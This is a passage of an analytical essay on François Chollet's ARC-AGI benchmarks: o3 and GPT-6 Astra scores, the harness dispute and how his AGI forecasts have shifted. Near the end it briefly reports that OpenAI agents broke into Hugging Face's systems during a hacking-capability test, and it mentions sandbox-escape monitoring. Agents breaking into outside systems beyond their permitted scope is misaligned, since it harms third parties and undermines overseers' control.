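| GPT-4o | 5% |
| o1-preview | 21% |
| o1 pro | about 50% |
| o3, smaller run | 76% |

Four years of larger models had raised the score by only five points. It then rose by some 70 points within months, once OpenAI began training models to reason at length. It is unclear how much of the rise came from this training, because OpenAI did not say how large o3 was. Lambert suspected that its underlying model was bigger than o1's, in which case ordinary scaling may also have helped.

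Chollet had used the term "program synthesis" broadly before o3 existed. In June he said that a leading competition entry, which retrained a language model on each puzzle, was effectively doing "a form of program synthesis", and that any high-scoring solution would probably need language models in some way. This earlier usage counts against an objection critics might raise, that he is stretching the term. They might argue that nothing could refute him if any long chain of reasoning counts as a program, because whatever solves the test would then be program synthesis.

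The treatment of o1 is harder to defend, because Knoop reversed his position on it in about six weeks. In October he said that o1 did not depart from the broader strategy of putting more into a model's training. In early December, in a message announcing the year's ARC Prize winners, he cited o1 as a working example of AI that had moved beyond pure deep learning by adding program search. He also declared that progress towards AGI was "no longer stalled" (ARC Prize, 2024). The message came out about two weeks before o3, so it wasn't an excuse for that result.

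On balance, o3 did not refute Chollet's claim that bigger models trained in the old way would fail his test. But it showed that he was wrong about how hard it would be to add what those models lacked, and probably about what the addition would look like. His misjudgment of the difficulty mattered most to anyone who had relied on him to judge how soon AI would improve.

Later work by people close to the test has mostly supported his view. Pfister and Jud (2025), who had both helped to run earlier ARC competitions, built on his distinction between skill and intelligence in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* to argue that o3 was not AGI. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) wrote that the defining theme of the 2025 contest was the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves a program for the specific task it is solving.

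### The version that OpenAI released

The o3 that the public received in April 2025 was a different model, and a weaker one on this test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives its scores at two settings for how long it reasons:

| Reasoning setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 41% | 1.9% |
| Medium | 53% | 2.9% |

At the high setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but the tasks it finished tended to be the easier ones, so ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

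OpenAI had not trained this version directly on ARC tasks, and had also allowed it less computing power per question and tuned it for chat. Nobody has separated these effects, so it is unclear how much of the December model's higher score came from training on ARC tasks. As Chollet had warned, o3 struggled with new puzzles. Its ARC-AGI-2 scores were far below the 30% he had mentioned, though he had been talking about the December model with a high computing budget.

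Chollet did not mention extinction risk in the December announcement or the January post. The closest comment came from Knoop, in the message about the prize winners. Knoop wrote that SB-1047, a Californian bill concerned with existential risks from AI, was based on the belief that scaling would lead to AGI. He thought the governor was right to veto it, because AGI still needed new ideas. Two weeks later, in the December announcement, Chollet said that o3 had overcome the basic limitation of language models.

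## How have his AGI forecasts moved since, and has his view of the danger moved with them?

Since mid-2024 Chollet has brought forward his forecast date for AGI at least twice.

| When he gave it | AGI forecast | Year implied | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024, as he later recalled it | About ten years away | About 2034 | Models kept growing without gaining fluid intelligence |
| August 2025, interview with Dwarkesh Patel | About five years away | About 2030 | Models had begun to adapt to new problems while working on them |
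| March 2026, podcast | 2030 or the early 2030s | 2030 to about 2033 | He expected his tests to have reached ARC-AGI-6 or 7 by then |
| September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra | Earlier than before | No year given | Progress came "about 2x faster than I anticipated" |

Five years from August 2025 is August 2030, so the second and third forecasts give nearly the same date. The big change came earlier, when he cut his estimate from ten years to five. About one year of that cut came from time passing between the two forecasts, and the other four came from a change of mind.

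The change was test-time adaptation. In a 2025 talk, summarised in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he argued that the field was moving towards it and away from simple scaling. He was still criticising large-scale pretraining late that year, when he said in an invited workshop talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), that it "has plateaued on true generalization".

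The March 2026 date fits his criterion for AGI, which is that people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. According to a machine-generated podcast summary from Summify, he predicted AGI by 2030, around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 a year later. At one version a year, ARC-AGI-6 would appear in 2029 and ARC-AGI-7 in 2030. So the forecast amounts to a guess that he and his colleagues can find three or four more kinds of task that AI systems fail.

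### Why the fall of ARC-AGI-2 barely moved his date

ARC-AGI-2 uses coloured grids like the first test, but its rules are more complicated, and several often apply at once. Chollet and colleagues report that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to that year's competition, and that the best reached 24% on the private tasks. Entries have to run on modest computing power without calling a commercial model, so the 24% is a poor guide to what the largest companies could do. By the time ARC-AGI-3 appeared, those companies' models had almost saturated ARC-AGI-2.

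ARC-AGI-2, a test on which o3 had failed, lasted only about a year. According to Summify, Chollet attributed the success on it to reinforcement learning after pretraining. He explained the success of coding agents (models that write and run software on their own) in a similar way, since a computer can check their work. In his view, the resulting skill does not necessarily come from higher fluid intelligence. If he is right, the ARC-AGI-2 results showed that companies had become very good at training for checkable tasks, which is a weaker reason to shorten his AGI forecast again than a rise in fluid intelligence would be.

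### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. According to ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, there are 135 games, some public and the rest wholly or partly secret. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and says that people can solve every game.

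The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Roughly, for each level that a model completes:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores 25%. If the model needs 100, it scores 1%. It gets no extra credit for needing fewer than 10.

Frontier models scored under 1% when the test appeared in March 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18% when ARC Prize tested them some weeks after their release. These figures look worse than they are, because a model could finish every level and still score 1% if it took ten times as many actions as a person. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports that one critic, who posts as @scaling01, complained that the organisers had designed the method to produce low scores. Critics also objected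 that the human figure at launch came from the second-best first attempt at a game rather than from an average player.

The penalty is harsh, but there is a good reason to have one. A score based only on completion would reward a program that tries every possible move and eventually finishes many games without understanding any of them. Counting actions also brings the test closer to Chollet's 2019 formula, in which needing more experience lowers a system's score.

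### Astra's two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize published two sets of results the same day, one for each harness it had used:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

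With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down and loses the rest of its reasoning between requests. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning, in a form outsiders cannot read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

Astra took good notes, inventing a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves it still had to make. But it evidently still lost a lot, because with its memory preserved and reasoning effort set to "none", it beat its own best standard score by 34 points. Oddly, its standard score was also higher at "none" than at "low". Perhaps a model that reasons less in private puts more into its notes, though ARC Prize offers no explanation.

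OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many outlets compared this with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains why that comparison was a mistake, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made it. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, a user called intenex quoted an estimate from the scorecard that Sol would get about 30% with OpenAI's harness. Astra therefore gained 55 points on the standard harness, or about 70 on OpenAI's. Both gains are very large, but smaller than the 92 points the headlines implied.

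It is harder to settle which score better describes Astra's ability. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to treat every company's model alike, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. According to eWeek, Chollet argued more broadly when the test came out that models did well only when people built elaborate scaffolding around them, and that the intelligence in the scaffolding was human. He said a true AGI would need no human in the loop.

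This is a good argument against a harness that contains hints about the games or a programmer's ready-made strategy. It is much weaker against the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's own reasoning and adds nothing about any game. Any developer can use the same features. Chollet could reply that deciding what to remember is part of intelligence, and that a general system should cope with a bad memory. But people don't have to play with one, so the 99.9% seems the fairer figure for comparing Astra with humans. The 62.7% is more useful for comparing it with other companies' models.

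Older models may also have had some of the ability already. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness that let Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, clear every level. Opus 5 had scored 30.2% with the standard harness.

ARC Prize compared Astra with humans using the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer. The median includes only people who completed the level, so those who gave up don't make the comparison easier for Astra. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has worked out how a game functions, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected humans to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

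This finding matters more for Chollet than the headline score, because he had long criticised AI systems for needing far more experience than people do, and Astra needed less than people within these games. The comparison doesn't count what Astra learned before it started, though Chollet's formula would. It also leaves out cost. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's cheapest run with the Provider Adapter cost $17,332 and covered only some of the 135 games, so it cost more than $128 a game.

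### "About 2x faster"

In February 2026, shortly before ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet wrote on X that he expected models to saturate it in "about one year". He said they did very badly with a minimal harness, but that scores would "go up fast" if the big laboratories targeted the test directly, as they had with ARC-AGI-2. After Astra's release, he recalled giving the same answer at the launch six months earlier and wrote that progress had therefore come "about 2x faster than I anticipated". Users quoted both posts in the discussion under intenex's comment.

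His arithmetic is about right, but only for the Provider Adapter. Astra's result came a little under six months after the launch and about seven months after the February post. With the standard harness, Astra was still at 62.7%, so by that measure his one-year forecast had not yet failed. He deserves credit for not using this as an excuse, given how he had spoken about harnesses in the spring.

One user in the discussion objected that nobody should measure the acceleration of AI by an offhand remark. Another asked whether the difference between six months and a year was so surprising. The missed forecast alone proves little. The companies may have targeted the test, which was the condition Chollet had attached to his forecast. A reader's comment at The Algorithmic Bridge linked to an OpenAI post titled *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*.

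But he had made the same kind of error with ARC-AGI-1, which o3 beat much sooner than he had expected in 2024. If his errors were random, some of these results should have come later than he predicted.

Each test has also lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about one, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months if you accept the Provider Adapter score. These figures exaggerate the acceleration, because almost no large companies were trying to solve the first test for most of those five years. Even so, the trend casts some doubt on a forecast that depends on three or four more tests lasting until 2030.

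Chollet's post about Astra, as users quoted it, gives no date for AGI. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese summary of an article in The Decoder, reports that he brought his AGI forecast forward but gives no year either. In March 2026, 2030 was roughly four years away, so if everything went twice as fast as he had expected, AGI would arrive around spring 2028. That date only illustrates what his words could mean and can't be attributed to him. Progress on one test may be a poor guide to how quickly the remaining problems will be solved.

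### What he still doubts

Chollet's organisation does not regard Astra as AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not prove AGI, and it repeated this in September in a post that Chollet reviewed before publication. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas the real world is open-ended. Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

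intenex thought the distinction had become artificial. If a model and its harness together can get a near-perfect score on the best-known test of progress towards AGI, after its makers have repeatedly made it harder, then the combination is effectively AGI. Another user replied that ARC-AGI had never worked like that. Its purpose was to find tasks that humans did well and AI did badly, so that companies would attack the gap. That is an accurate account of Chollet's position since 2024. The same user then turned it against him, claiming that the gaps usually close with a larger model and more computing power, and not with the new ideas he says are needed. OpenAI's announcement doesn't settle this.

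Some of Astra's other results go beyond closed-ended games. Pixel Magazine reports that it solved two of the 68 open problems in a new mathematics benchmark, with computer-verified proofs, and that no other model solved any. Chollet could explain this the way he explains coding agents, since a computer can check the work in mathematics too, but that explanation is becoming less reassuring as the number of such fields grows.

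In July 2026 he also predicted that current AI would not cause mass unemployment. This is compatible with AGI arriving around 2030, because he was talking about the systems of that summer. It also fits his warning after o3 that people should plan for AI to compete with human work, since competition need not put most people out of a job. But he made the prediction two months before Astra, and he might want to revisit it now that he has found progress to be twice as fast as he expected.

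Early measurements of Astra give him some support. TNW reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra did worse than the older model, Sol, on a set of tasks weighted by their economic value. Astra scored around 80 Elo points lower, which means that judges would prefer Sol's work in about 61% of comparisons. Astra gained a similar amount on long office-type assignments. Still, a model can improve enormously on ARC-AGI-3 without getting better at much of the work people are paid to do.

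### What he has said about the danger

Chollet's AGI forecasts have changed, but he does not appear to have publicly repeated, softened or withdrawn his 2023 position on extinction risk since the start of 2025.

His closest remark came in March 2026, when he said that it was too late to stop AI progress. This implies that a pause on AI development can't work, but leaves open whether one would be desirable if it could. Someone could say the same thing whether they expected AI to be harmless or catastrophic. The remark also doesn't show what he thinks of regulation, since a government can set safety rules for a technology without trying to stop it.

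Two events in 2026 gave Chollet occasion to say more about the danger. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. People who worry about losing control of AI have long described incidents of this general kind. No comment from Chollet on the break-in has come to light. Astra was released in September, and his post about it was about capability. He wrote that the speed of progress would surprise many people, and that the new models would "challenge the views of AI" that people had formed by using older ones. He did not say whether this applied to his own view of the danger, which he had stated when GPT-4 was the leading model.

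His silence is weak evidence either way. He may still think the 2023 claim is too obvious to need defending, or he may have become less sure and prefer not to say so. He may also say little about it because people tend to talk about what they work on, which in his case is measuring intelligence.

That work has nevertheless brought his organisation close to the subject. ARC Prize noted that when it let Astra write and run its own code in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, it saw no evidence that the model tried to break out. It is also considering how its next tests could evaluate "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves AI. This treats the speed of self-improvement as a question for experiment, whereas Chollet's 2017 essay presented it as more or less settled. He can want to measure it without abandoning the essay's view, which a good test might support.
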